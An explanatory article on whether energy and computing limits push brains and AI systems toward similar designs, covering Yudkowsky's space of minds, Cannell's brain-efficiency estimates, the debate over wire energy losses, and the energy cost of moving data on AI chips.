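# Do physical and computational limits force intelligent systems into similar designs?

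## The claim that physics narrows the forms of intelligence

Anything that thinks or learns, whether an animal's brain or a computer program, uses energy, space and time, and the laws of physics limit how little of each it can use. Whether those limits also determine its internal design is an open question in neuroscience, computer engineering and AI research. The set of all possible designs for a task is called its design space, and known designs are a sample from it. If only a small part of that space is efficient, designers working separately should arrive at similar designs, and so should machines that design other machines. If efficient designs are scattered throughout the space, today's brains and AI systems are a poor guide to later systems.

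The question has become practical because AI systems now help design AI systems. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would leave human intelligence far behind. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) discusses Good's idea alongside recent figures. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of its merged code. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two. It attributed most of the speed-up, "with substantial uncertainty", to AI help with coding. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports an OpenAI employee's account that training new experimental models is largely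 automated, with AI systems running the experiments and humans directing them.

### Yudkowsky's space of possible minds

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, described the now-disputed view that possible minds vary far more than human minds do. He pictured all humans as a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ much. The dot sits inside an ellipse of transhuman minds, which are smarter than people but still people in some sense. Around that is a larger volume of posthuman minds, and around that a sphere of all possible minds, including AI systems too strange to count even as posthuman. Yudkowsky wrote that two AI designs could have less in common than a human has with a petunia. Humans and petunias share inherited parts, such as the molecular machine ATP synthase, but two AI systems need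 not share an ancestor. Combined with Good's argument, this view is worrying because there is no obvious reason to expect a system that repeatedly redesigns itself to stay near any design that people have studied.

Phil Goetz, commenting on the essay, agreed that the space is very large but rejected the argument from ATP synthase. He argued that sharing parts does not make two designs similar, just as *Hamlet* does not resemble an English menu because both contain the word "the".

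Yudkowsky also argues from the number of possible minds. A trillion bits are enough to specify any one of about two to the trillionth power different minds, so a statement about all of them has that many chances to be false. The arithmetic is right, but it shows less than it seems to. A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, turns numbers into other numbers using a long list of adjustable values called weights. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a table of weights and adds up the products. This operation, called matrix multiplication, makes up most of the network's arithmetic. In gradient descent, the procedure used to train the network, a computer measures the network's error on some examples, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes all those changes and starts again.

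A transformer, the network design behind most large language models, relates every token (a word or piece of a word) to earlier ones. A transformer with 62.5 billion weights of 16 bits each fills exactly a trillion bits. Yudkowsky's count includes every setting of those weights separately, although nearly all of them do nothing useful. All of these settings have the same structure and can run on the same chips, so an astronomical number of possible minds is compatible with a handful of designs.

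*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) maps existing cells, animals, insect colonies, robots and AI programs along axes such as agency and computational complexity, in rough relative positions. These systems cluster together and leave large regions empty, which the paper attributes to evolutionary accident, physical constraints and the limits of design. For the simplest kinds of cognition, which don't involve neurons, it adds that systems in the empty regions may be possible even though neither nature nor engineers have produced them so far. Known designs may therefore cluster because other designs don't work, or because other designs haven't been tried.

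### The reply in seven steps

Jacob Cannell, who writes on neuroscience and machine learning, gave the reply its physical form in *Brain Efficiency* (2022). Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, gave it a machine-learning form a year later. Put together, their reasoning runs:

1. Computing costs energy, time and space.
2. Moving data costs more than doing arithmetic on it.
3. Large computations must run in parallel, with many steps at once.
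4. Few designs are efficient under these costs.
5. Competition, between animals or between companies, selects efficient designs.
6. Evolution and engineering have already arrived at the same ones.
7. So the successors that AI systems design will be recognizable too.

Cannell argues that if brains are close to the best that physics allows, as his energy estimates suggest, then artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) "necessarily becomes neuromorphic or brain-like". Neuromorphic hardware stores data and computes in the same place, as a synapse does. His conclusion covers only conventional machines, because he sets superconducting circuits aside as impractical for the foreseeable future. A designer better than humans might find them practical.

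The hardware literature supports premise 2. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), a paper on brain-like AI architectures, cites surveys finding that moving data accounts for most of the energy used by deep-learning chips. Cannell uses the same fact to argue for parallel machines. Computer scientists usually rate an algorithm by how its number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. Comparing every item with every other takes about n² steps, while a good sorting method takes about n log n. For a million items, that is a trillion steps against about 20 million. Cannell objects that this measure counts every step equally, although fetching a number from memory takes more time and energy the farther away the memory is. Because no signal travels faster than light, a machine 10 centimeters square that carries out one instruction at a time, each needing a value from a random place in its memory,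 can manage only a few billion instructions a second. Cannell estimates that a fully parallel device of that size could at best carry out about 10¹⁶ times as many. That estimate assumes the work can be split into independent parts. When each step needs the result of the one before, the extra processors stand idle.

The first doubtful premise is premise 4, that few designs are efficient. Cannell's clearest example is matrix multiplication, for which efficient analog circuits have a known layout, the crossbar. Input wires run one way, output wires run across them, and a small device at each crossing stores one weight and multiplies the input by it. In this case, the task and the physical constraints do determine the layout. But the crossbar is best for only one operation, and the example leaves open whether every efficient intelligence must rely on that operation.

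An earlier essay, Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), tries to answer the question from neuroscience. It proposes that evolution supplies a general learning procedure, a reward system and a rough layout, and that experience supplies nearly everything else. Artificial systems with similar procedures and experience should then develop similar minds. The best-known evidence is an experiment from 2000 in which Sharma and colleagues rerouted nerves from the eyes of ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That tissue developed the features of visual cortex, and the animals could see with it, though less well than usual. A reader objected that brain regions specialize in much the same way across individuals and even species, that damage to one region can cause a specific and lasting disability, and that many newborn mammals are immediately capable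 of complex behavior. Cannell replied that damage to hardware also damages whatever it has learned. Even on Cannell's reading, the experiment shows that one patch of cortex can do another's job, but not whether something quite unlike cortex could do it too.

Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, argues for premise 4 without relying on physics. Real data with many dimensions usually cluster in thin regions separated by large empty ones, and Pope expects the same of minds. On this view, the powerful minds that people could build in the near future occupy a small region, and the learning processes able to produce them occupy a far smaller one. Brains and current AI systems both learn mostly by prediction, with a smaller amount of reward to direct behavior, although AI researchers were mostly not trying to copy the brain. Pope adds that training on human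 text makes the two more similar still. Pope also lists eleven other approaches that researchers had tried, most of which did not work very well. The eleven include networks that edit their own weights, networks that train other networks, and learning rules modeled on biological neurons.

This is decent evidence about what human researchers could find by early 2023 with their time and budgets. Pope's experimental evidence is narrower. In one study, the experimenters trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million weights by adjusting only 40 numbers. They held the network design and the data fixed, so the result shows how much two training runs of the same design can differ, but is little evidence about how many other designs would work.

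### Forced moves

An earlier form of both versions appears in Minsky (1985), *Communication with Alien Intelligence*. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued that aliens would think somewhat as people do, because every problem-solver faces limits of space, time and materials, and because simple ideas have few simple alternatives. He and a student, Daniel Bobrow, had listed the simplest Turing machines, abstract computers that read and write symbols according to a short table of rules. Most of the first few thousand stopped, erased their input or got stuck in loops. All those that did anything interesting counted. Minsky called his arguments "very weak" and allowed that they might hold only for the early stages of mental evolution. They might therefore not apply to a machine many design generations removed from today's.

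The idea is usually called a "forced move", a term the philosopher Daniel Dennett took from chess, where it means the only move that avoids disaster, even though the rules allow others. *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (Dennett, 1995) applies the term to the space of possible designs. Having a metabolism is a forced move for any living thing. Eyes are not, since plants do without them, but they are so useful to things that move about in the light that finding them on another planet should surprise nobody. A move can be forced for deep reasons, in physics, mathematics or logic, or for shallow, historical ones. The QWERTY keyboard is a historical case, because other layouts were once possible, but an accident led everyone to adopt this one and switching is no longer practical. A network design that every AI company uses might be forced for either kind of reason. If companies use it only because it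 suits existing chips and software, a designer able to replace both is free to choose another.

Prescott (2007), in *Forced Moves or Good Tricks in Design Space?*, looked for forced moves in nervous systems, alongside "good tricks", which work well but aren't the only solutions. Jellyfish largely lack special machinery for choosing between actions. Prescott concluded that central structures for this purpose were probably a forced move in vertebrates because, as brains grew, they had to limit the resources their connections used. If that is right, a physical limit did force a structure, but only in brains above a certain size.

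### Convergence and copying

Similar designs support the reply only when they arose independently. Convergence occurs when independent design processes reach similar solutions. Homology, which is similarity between species due to a common ancestor, is not evidence of convergence. Dennett's test is whether a feature had to be that way. Nobody would be surprised if aliens used the same arithmetic as people, because arithmetic is right. But aliens who wrote the numeral 5 as people do must have had contact with Earth, because countless other shapes would work.

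Cannell describes deep learning (the training of many-layered networks) as successful reverse engineering of the brain, but then counts the likeness between the two as a case of biology and technology converging. This weakens the argument, because a copy that works well shows only that the original design is good, not that it is the only good one. Pope partly answers this objection by pointing out that most AI researchers had no intention of imitating the brain, but the artificial neuron still began as a simplified model of the real one.

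*Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) counts 14 neural network features that different groups invented three or more times. It counts five origins for attention, a way of weighting the parts of an input by their relevance, or four if the origins must come from different fields and share no authors. But there are only about 20 groups, and they read each other's papers, so their inventions are not independent enough to count as convergence in the biological sense.

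*The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) relies more on similarities between brains and machines. Evolution and AI training can both arrive at certain efficient ways of representing the world, despite using different materials and processes, so the paper infers that a physical constraint is behind both. It also predicts differences, because limits on wiring and energy push brains toward sparse signals and local learning rules, while machines with spare computing power can use dense signals. This is reasonable, but it makes the view hard to test unless someone states in advance which features should match. Otherwise, any similarity can be counted as support and any difference can be attributed to different constraints.

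### Limits on performance and limits on form

Physics can limit how well a design performs without limiting the form it takes. A limit on performance means that no design can do a given job with less than some minimum amount of resources. A limit on form means that every design close to that minimum shares some feature.

Birds and aircraft obey the same laws of aerodynamics. In level flight, both must push enough air downward to hold up their weight, which creates drag. A bird gets its thrust by flapping its wings, while an airliner has rigid wings and separate engines, weighs hundreds of tons and flies at close to the speed of sound. But both have wings, so the laws of aerodynamics did narrow their form at that more general level.

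The reply's step from the cost limit to a shared form requires premise 4. It also requires designs to sit close to the limit, because clumsy designs of many shapes can survive far from it. The other side of the debate has the same gap between physical limits and design. A Lawfare article on the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gives as one reason to expect superhuman AI that no law of physics holds silicon minds below biological ones. That reason concerns performance, and a machine could far outdo the brain and still have a familiar design.

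How alike two systems are depends on the level of description at which one compares them.

| Level of description | What one asks | Brains and current AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Physical medium | What carries the signals? | Ions crossing membranes; electrons in silicon |
| Hardware organization | Where do memory and computation sit? | Together in synapses; mostly apart on chips |
| Network structure and learning rule | Which units connect, and what changes the connections? | Many feedback loops and a disputed learning rule; layers and gradient descent |
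| Learned representations | What do the units respond to? | Edges, in the early stages of vision in both |
| Aims | What does the system act to bring about? | Food, safety, company; whatever training instilled |

Limits on energy and data movement most directly affect how hardware is organized. Even so, systems that share a function can be organized differently. *The Giant Hippocampus* points out that related functions turn up in brain circuits that differ in layering, cell types and long-range wiring. None of the seven premises concerns aims. Two systems with the same chips, structure and learning rule will pursue different ends if their training rewards different things, so a successor could be familiar on the other four levels and still have alien aims.

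"Limit" also has several meanings in this debate. A physical limit follows from the laws of nature. The Landauer limit, for instance, is the least energy a computer can dissipate when it erases one bit. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. An engineering limit comes from current materials, manufacturing or cost, and better engineering can move it. Most limits on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between memory and processor, are engineering limits.

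The other limits come from mathematics. A proven bound is a theorem that no algorithm in a stated model of computation can beat a certain level of performance. For example, any method that sorts only by comparing pairs of items needs at least about n log n comparisons for some lists of n items. A method that reads the digits of the numbers is outside that model, so the bound does not apply to it. A conjectured bound is one that researchers believe but have not proved, or have derived from an unproved assumption, and it may turn out to be false.

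The premises have different kinds of support. Erasing information takes energy because of physical law. Moving data takes more energy than arithmetic partly because a signal loses energy along every stretch of ordinary wire, and partly because chips are built with the memory far from the processor. Cannell and Pope base the claim that few designs are efficient on the designs that evolution and engineers have found so far, not on a theorem.

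## The human brain and the energy cost of computing

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly what a small laptop uses. Cannell's prediction that AI will become brain-like depends on the brain doing nearly as much computing with that power as physics allows.

### The least energy for erasing a bit

Imagine a box with a partition down the middle and one particle inside. A particle on the left means 0, and a particle on the right means 1. To erase the bit, a machine must leave the particle on the left, using the same procedure wherever the particle began. The energy cost follows in four steps:

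1. Before the erasure there are two places the particle could be, and afterward there is one.
2. The entropy of a system is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant and W is the number of arrangements the system could be in. The box's entropy therefore falls by k ln 2.
3. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy does not fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
4. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb an amount of heat Q. So Q must be at least kT ln 2.

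Rolf Landauer of IBM published this principle in 1961, as Physics World recounts. The amount of heat is so small that nobody measured it for half a century. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) reports the first measurement, made by tracking a tiny bead as it flipped between two wells created by a laser. The same minimum applies when a machine overwrites a bit of unknown value with a copy of another bit. Four possible pairs of values (00, 01, 10 and 11) become two (00 and 11), so the number of arrangements halves again.

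Practical computers need more energy per bit than the Landauer limit because heat constantly jostles their parts. At room temperature, the limit is about 0.018 electronvolts. One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. If an energy barrier of height E holds a bit in place, the chance that jostling carries the bit over the barrier is roughly e^(−E/kT). With a barrier as low as the Landauer limit, that chance is one half, so the bit is useless. At 0.1 electronvolts it is about 1 in 50, and at 1 electronvolt about 2 in 10¹⁷. Even at 1 electronvolt, a chip with ten billion transistors switching a billion times a second would make more than a hundred errors a second. Cannell therefore uses a range from 0.1 electronvolts per bit for unreliable signals to 1 for reliable ones.

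The energy lost in erasing a bit can be less than the height of the barrier. Ordinary chips lose the full amount because they throw away the whole signal with each erasure. *Time and energy costs to erase a bit* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, calculates that a gentler procedure can erase a bit reliably for an energy on the order of kT. The machine lowers the barrier, raises the energy of the unwanted state slowly enough for the particle to leave it, and puts the barrier back. Cannell objected that moving the barrier means moving other particles, which need the same protection from noise. He also quoted Mike Frank, an expert on low-energy computing, as saying that any reliable device that erases bits must lose about 1 electronvolt per operation. Frank then joined the discussion and explained that he had meant conventional designs. He said that more complicated procedures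 can get closer to the physical limit of kT ln 2, though they generally take longer. He added that most calculations of this kind leave out the energy needed to run the control machinery.

### Cannell's estimate for the brain

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell applies these figures first to the brain's wiring and then to its synapses, the junctions between neurons. He treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometer long, close to the wavelength of an electron with 1 electronvolt of energy. If each tile uses 1 electronvolt to pass on a bit, the wire uses about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometer, or 100 femtojoules per bit per millimeter (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). Cannell allows that a wire with a lower voltage and elaborate error correction could use about 10 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, and he notes that real chip wires fall in this range.

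The brain's wires are axons, which carry signals away from neurons, and dendrites, which bring them in. Cannell's figures imply a total length of about a billion meters, or 10¹⁸ nanometers. At an average of 10 bits per second and 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometer, the wiring needs 10 × 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per second, or 1 watt. With less reliable signals, it needs about 0.1 watts.

Cannell treats each synapse as an analog multiplier. An incoming spike (the brief electrical pulse neurons use as a signal) has an effect proportional to the synapse's strength, much as an artificial network multiplies an input by a weight. The brain has 100 to 200 trillion synapses, each active about once every two seconds. Cannell counts each event as one to ten multiplications, which gives a total of roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second.

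More precise multiplications take more energy. When N independent particles carry a signal, the number that arrive varies randomly by about √N. Telling 256 levels apart, which is 8-bit precision, takes a signal about 256 times as large as its noise, so √N must be about 256 and N about 65,000. Cannell rounds this up to 100,000 particles, at 0.1 electronvolts each. The brain's synapses then need about 0.1 to 1 watt, or a little more.

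Together, the brain's wires and synapses need between about 0.2 and 2 watts. Cannell puts the brain's actual use at 10 watts and concludes that it is within about one order of magnitude of the minimum for its size. A smaller brain would have a lower minimum because its wires would be shorter. With the usual figure of 20 watts, the human brain uses 10 to 100 times its minimum.

The 8-bit precision is the weakest number in this calculation. Cannell supports it partly with evidence from artificial networks, which need about 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn, and partly with measurements of synapses in the hippocampus, which averaged about 5 bits. At 5 bits, the same formula needs only about 1,000 particles, so the minimum energy falls by a factor of 64. Cannell acknowledges that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but argues that the precise ones account for most of the total energy because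 the energy required rises so steeply with precision.

Yudkowsky had estimated that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature, because neurons must pump thousands of ions back across their membranes after every spike. He repeated the point in the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023). A synapse releases about 10,000 molecules to transmit one spike and then takes them back up, and he could not see how such a system could be near the limit. Cannell replied that besides transmitting a bit, a synapse stores a weight, multiplies by it and updates it, and that a digital circuit would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more to do the same.

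The two estimates are closer than they look. Cannell's minimum for one synaptic operation is 100,000 × 0.1 electronvolts, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, which is about half a million times the Landauer limit. Yudkowsky's figure is about right if a synaptic event does no more useful work than erasing a single bit, while Cannell's is about right if thinking requires an 8-bit multiplication at each synapse, done with noisy particles. Thermodynamics can't settle which description is correct. Yudkowsky pressed this point, replying that nothing in Cannell's list explained why so many molecules and ions were necessary.

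### The dispute over wires

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered the prize in April 2023, hoping that people with the right expertise would check Cannell's technical claims. More than a hundred comments followed, and most of the sharpest ones were about the tiles.

Cannell's tile is a very small computer that holds one bit, takes in a new one from the left and sends it on to the right. Each new bit overwrites the old one, and this erasure uses energy. A tile could in principle pass a bit along without erasing anything, but Cannell argued that noise would then build up from tile to tile until the message was lost. He defended the tiles' tiny size by imagining a wire repeatedly cut in half. If the wire needs 1 electronvolt to deliver a bit reliably to whatever is at its end, then so does each half, each quarter, and so on down to pieces the size of an electron's wavelength.

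Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, rejected this picture in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). He considered a wire 100 micrometers long, with the voltage at one end rising over a tenth of a nanosecond. A signal moving at half the speed of light crosses that wire in less than a hundredth of that time, so the voltage rises along the whole wire together. Neighboring "tiles" are therefore never at different voltages, so there are never four combinations to reduce to two, and the argument for a minimum energy use doesn't apply. Cannell replied that the bit on every piece of wire still has to stay stable despite noise from the surroundings. Byrnes answered that the textbook formulas for electrical noise, which engineers have tested thoroughly, include no such buildup of noise.

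Byrnes also had to explain why Cannell's formula roughly matches real chips. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, because at lower voltages too many electrons leak over its barrier. A wire could carry the same information at about 0.7 millivolts, but chips use the higher voltage for both because that is by far the easiest design to build. Changing a wire's voltage means charging or discharging it like a capacitor, and the energy lost rises with the square of the voltage. A voltage nearly a thousand times higher than the wire needs therefore wastes nearly a million times the energy. With Byrnes's round figure for the wire's capacitance, the loss is about 11 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, almost the same as the low end of Cannell's range. On this account, thermal noise does determine how much energy today's chips use, but through the switches rather than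 the wires. A chip with microscopic voltage converters, or with switches that work at a millivolt, could avoid most of the loss. Byrnes thought several such devices were sound in principle but did not expect any of them soon.

A commenter on Byrnes's post traced the tile idea to papers by Ralph Cavin, Victor Zhirnov and colleagues on the smallest possible transistors. Those papers use tiles for chips packed so densely that each switch passes its output to about four neighbors a few nanometers away. For long wires, they use the same capacitance formula as Byrnes.

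The most concrete test came from spxtr, a pseudonymous physicist who works on nanoelectronics. Ege Erdil, another participant, had wondered whether a real cable could beat Cannell's figures, and doubted it. As Gietelink Oldenziel's *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) records, spxtr worked out the case of a 100-meter coaxial cable:

- One watt goes in at one end, at a frequency of 5 gigahertz. By spxtr's figures, 0.094 watts come out at the other end and the cable turns 0.906 watts into heat.
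- Thermal noise in the cable, at 100 °C and over a 5-gigahertz band, is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ watts.
- By the Shannon–Hartley theorem, the most information a channel can carry is B log₂(1 + S/N), where B is the bandwidth, S the power received and N the noise. Here that is about 160 billion bits a second.
- Dividing 0.906 watts by 160 billion bits a second, and then by 100,000 millimeters, gives about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimeter.

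Cannell's supposed floor was about 10, more than 150 times as much. The cable's quoted loss of 10.9 decibels means that 0.081 watts come out, not 0.094, but this correction hardly changes the answer. Erdil found the calculation fairly convincing and added that the energy per bit keeps falling as the input power is reduced.

Cannell replied that real cable equipment uses 1 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, well above spxtr's theoretical figure, though spxtr pointed out that those numbers include the powered electronics at each end. Cannell also said that he had been discussing the wires inside chips and brains, and had set aside methods such as light, which can send a signal without losing its energy. A coaxial cable is far thicker than a chip wire. In a comment on Byrnes's post, he called his use of the word "fundamental" regrettable. He had meant that designers face a trade-off. They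 can save energy by using thicker wires or slower signals, but they can't have a wire that is tiny, fast and energy-efficient all at once.

Cannell estimated that the thinnest axons use about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometer. Axons with a fatty insulating sheath use about 5 × 10⁻²¹, which is close to the figures for copper wires on chips and for coaxial cables. Evolution and engineering had worked separately and with very different materials, so he took the agreement as a sign that both had reached the same limit.

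This is a fair use of convergence, but the convergence is on a level of performance. A copper wire carries a voltage along its whole length almost at once, whereas an axon rebuilds its spike as it goes, by letting ions through its membrane and pumping them back. Cannell said his tiles describe axons more naturally than copper. If so, his estimate may be a reasonable guide to how much energy signaling takes in salty water and fat, but a poor guide to what a designer could achieve with metal.

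Gietelink Oldenziel awarded $150 each to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil and Erdil, and also singled out spxtr's cable example. He described himself as a layman and judged entries on whether they moved the debate forward, not on who was right. He had once been sympathetic enough to Cannell's ideas to give a talk on them, but he now wrote that the tile model "seems likely invalid". He still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible and important.

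### Where the brain's energy goes

In 2001, the neuroscientists David Attwell and Simon Laughlin published the standard energy budget for signaling in the gray matter of rodents. They estimated that spikes take 47% of the energy used for signaling, the effects of the transmitter glutamate on receiving neurons 34%, and keeping neurons ready to fire 13%. Because neural activity uses so much energy, they predicted that a brain should keep no more than about 15% of its neurons active at once.

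In 2021, William Levy and Victoria Calvert drew up an energy budget for the human cortex that divided energy use differently, separating computation, in which a neuron combines its inputs, from communication, which covers sending spikes and releasing transmitter. Computation took about 0.1 watts and communication about 3.5 watts. The rest of the brain's 20 watts goes to other brain regions, upkeep and heat lost in turning sugar into usable fuel. Cannell is therefore right that the brain uses more energy to move signals than to combine them, and the margin is wider than he estimated. But Levy and Calvert also found that a neuron's computation is about 10⁸ times less energy-efficient than the theoretical best.

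| Estimate | Distance from the limit | What the limit is for |
|---|---|---|
| Cannell | About 10 times | Brain-sized wiring and 8-bit multiplication, using signals that lose their energy |
| Yudkowsky | About 500,000 times | The brain's computation at its working temperature |
| Levy and Calvert | About 100,000,000 times | The information a neuron computes from its inputs |

All three put the brain's energy use at about the same level, but they count different things as useful work. The more abstract the description of that work, the more wasteful the brain looks.

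Physicists whom the funder Open Philanthropy interviewed in 2020 also differed on how energy-efficient the brain is. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), David Wolpert argues that an organ that uses this much energy has presumably been under heavy selection pressure to save it. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Jess Riedel considers it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit, and gives the example of living systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. Both can be right, because selection can remove the waste that cells are able to avoid and still leave the brain far less efficient than other materials would allow.

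There is good experimental evidence that energy constrains how brains compute. Zahid Padamsey, Nathalie Rochefort and colleagues reported in 2022 that the visual cortex of underfed mice cut the energy spent on synaptic currents by 29%. Its neurons fired about as often as before but responded less selectively, and the mice became worse at telling similar images apart. Mouse cortex evidently gives up some precision to save energy when food is scarce.

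### From an efficient brain to brain-like machines

An animal has to get all its energy from food, but the designers of an AI system can buy electricity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, raised this objection in the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, asking why anyone would care if an AI used ten thousand times as much energy per computation as the mathematician John von Neumann, provided it was smarter than him in every way and thought a thousand times faster. Cannell himself estimated that 1,000 graphics chips could run 1,000 brain-sized agents on about a megawatt. That is a kilowatt each, or about $2,000 a year for power and cooling, which is a trivial expense for a machine that can do a skilled person's job.

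Byrnes went further in the prize thread, arguing that a machine that matched a human brain but used a thousand times as much power would still cost less to run than the local minimum wage. He expected the world to run out of chips long before it ran out of electricity for them.

Cannell largely conceded this for early systems, because energy probably would not be most of their running cost. He argued that energy becomes the limit later, when there are many of them. If each machine mind needs 20 kilowatts, the world's entire power output, which he put at about 5 terawatts, would support only 250 million. A design ten times as efficient would support ten times as many, so whoever had it would win.

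That is a sound argument for expecting pressure toward efficiency eventually, but it doesn't show when. It is less informative about what the efficient designs will look like. Hundreds of millions of machine minds could do a lot of engineering before the pressure became severe, including work on the low-voltage switches that Byrnes described or on ways of computing that avoid erasing bits.

Cannell has a more specific reason to expect resemblance, based on the brain's speed. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second. A person recognizes an object in a tenth of a second to a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred sequential steps. Cannell infers that the brain has found procedures with nearly the fewest possible steps, and that the fastest possible minds will have to use similar ones. He attributes neurons' slowness to the energy that faster firing would require.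 A brain-like device that uses 10 watts at a kilohertz would use 10 kilowatts at a megahertz and 10 megawatts at a gigahertz, and its surface would become hotter than the sun's.

That temperature applies to an object that cools only by radiation, as commenters soon noticed. Brains and chips both lose heat to a moving fluid. One reader of *Brain Efficiency* calculated that water flowing at 100 meters a second through pipes with a total cross-section of 10 by 10 centimeters could carry off 400 megawatts while warming from 0 to 100 °C. Getting the water close to every component would be hard to engineer but physically possible. Cannell replied that the temperature was meant only as a starting point and that his main conclusions did not depend on it.

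If machines can run faster than neurons, they can also use procedures that would take brains too long. A comment on the same post uses the example of calculating a sine. A programmer with only two clock cycles has to look up the answer in a huge stored table, but one with 200 can calculate it with a short formula that needs almost no memory. Evolution could not have found an image-recognition method that takes a thousand steps in sequence, however economical, because an animal using it would react too slowly. The brain's tight energy budget may therefore have shaped its methods just as Cannell describes. If it did, a designer without that budget would have less reason to copy them.

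The comparison between brains and chips also mixes different units. Cannell compares the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second with the arithmetic operations of a graphics chip. In the award post, a commenter named Max objected that a chip's rating measures what the whole machine can do for a user: it accepts a million pairs of numbers and returns a million products. Nobody can use a brain this way. A person who multiplies two long numbers in a few minutes performs less than 0.01 operations a second. In the earlier thread, Max compared the brain with a container of gas. Simulating the gas might take 10¹⁵ operations a second, but that doesn't mean the gas is performing them.

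Cannell replied that the same complaint applies to chips, which often waste most of their rated capacity on multiplying by zero. He said that how well a system uses its hardware is a question about software. This is a reasonable defense of his hardware estimate, but the argument about design also has to show that thinking requires the brain's synaptic operations. The estimate shows at most that the brain uses little energy to perform them.

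*New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain* (2020) describes Joseph Carlsmith's study for Open Philanthropy. His main approach estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce what the brain can do. A program that reached the same abilities by other means might need much less. In an interview published by Open Philanthropy, the physicist Jared Kaplan said that figures based on Landauer's limit give only a very loose upper bound on the brain's computing. He compared them to using the world's population as an upper bound on the number of fraudulent votes in an American election.

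Human brains evidently support very different abilities within the same power limit and the same general anatomy, so the energy figure leaves much undetermined. As a participant in the prize thread remarked, Einstein's brain did not use twice the watts of anyone else's.

Cannell argues that efficient hardware will be neuromorphic. Another reader of *Brain Efficiency* thought the word overstated the resemblance to brains, like calling aircraft "birdomorphic" because they have wings. The reader expected that if a chip that computes inside its memory went on sale, existing AI software would run on it and the people who write that software would barely notice.

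## AI chips and the cost of moving data

AI chips, like brains, use more energy to move signals than to combine them. If that leaves only a few efficient layouts, chip designers should end up storing each weight next to the circuit that multiplies by it, even if they have never studied neurons.

### Why fetching a number costs more than multiplying it

Each time a chip changes the voltage on a wire to send a bit, it loses ½CV² of energy, where V is the voltage and C is the wire's capacitance, the charge it stores per volt. Longer wires have more capacitance, so sending a bit farther takes more energy. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that the capacitance of chip wires stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimeter from 2007 to 2022, while transistors kept shrinking. At about 0.7 volts, a millimeter of wire therefore loses about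 0.05 picojoules per bit (a picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules).

An 8-bit number needs eight wires, so moving it one millimeter takes up to 0.4 picojoules. Multiplying two such numbers and adding the result to a running total takes only about 0.25 picojoules, according to a gate-by-gate simulation of the circuit for a recent manufacturing process (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026, *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*). A large AI chip is nearly three centimeters across, and most of the data it uses is stored off the chip.

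Chips use two main kinds of memory. SRAM holds each bit in a small loop of transistors on the processor. It is fast but takes up a lot of space. DRAM holds each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, usually on a separate chip, and takes much less space. Reading DRAM requires sensing and refilling a whole row of capacitors, then sending the bits along wires to the processor. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM stacked right beside the processor.

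Mark Horowitz of Stanford University gave the best-known figures for this energy use in 2014, and Simon Fraser University's *DSA Metrics* reproduces them. The recent figures come from Manohararajah and Thangarasa, *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026), *LLMET* (2026) and *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026). All the figures are in picojoules per 8-bit number.

| Operation | Horowitz, 2014 | Recent figures |
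|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.25, including an addition |
| Read from on-chip SRAM | 1.25 (8 kilobytes) | 4 to 7 (40 to 128 megabytes) |
| Read from ordinary DRAM | 160 | About 160 |
| Read from HBM | Not included | 30 to 55 |

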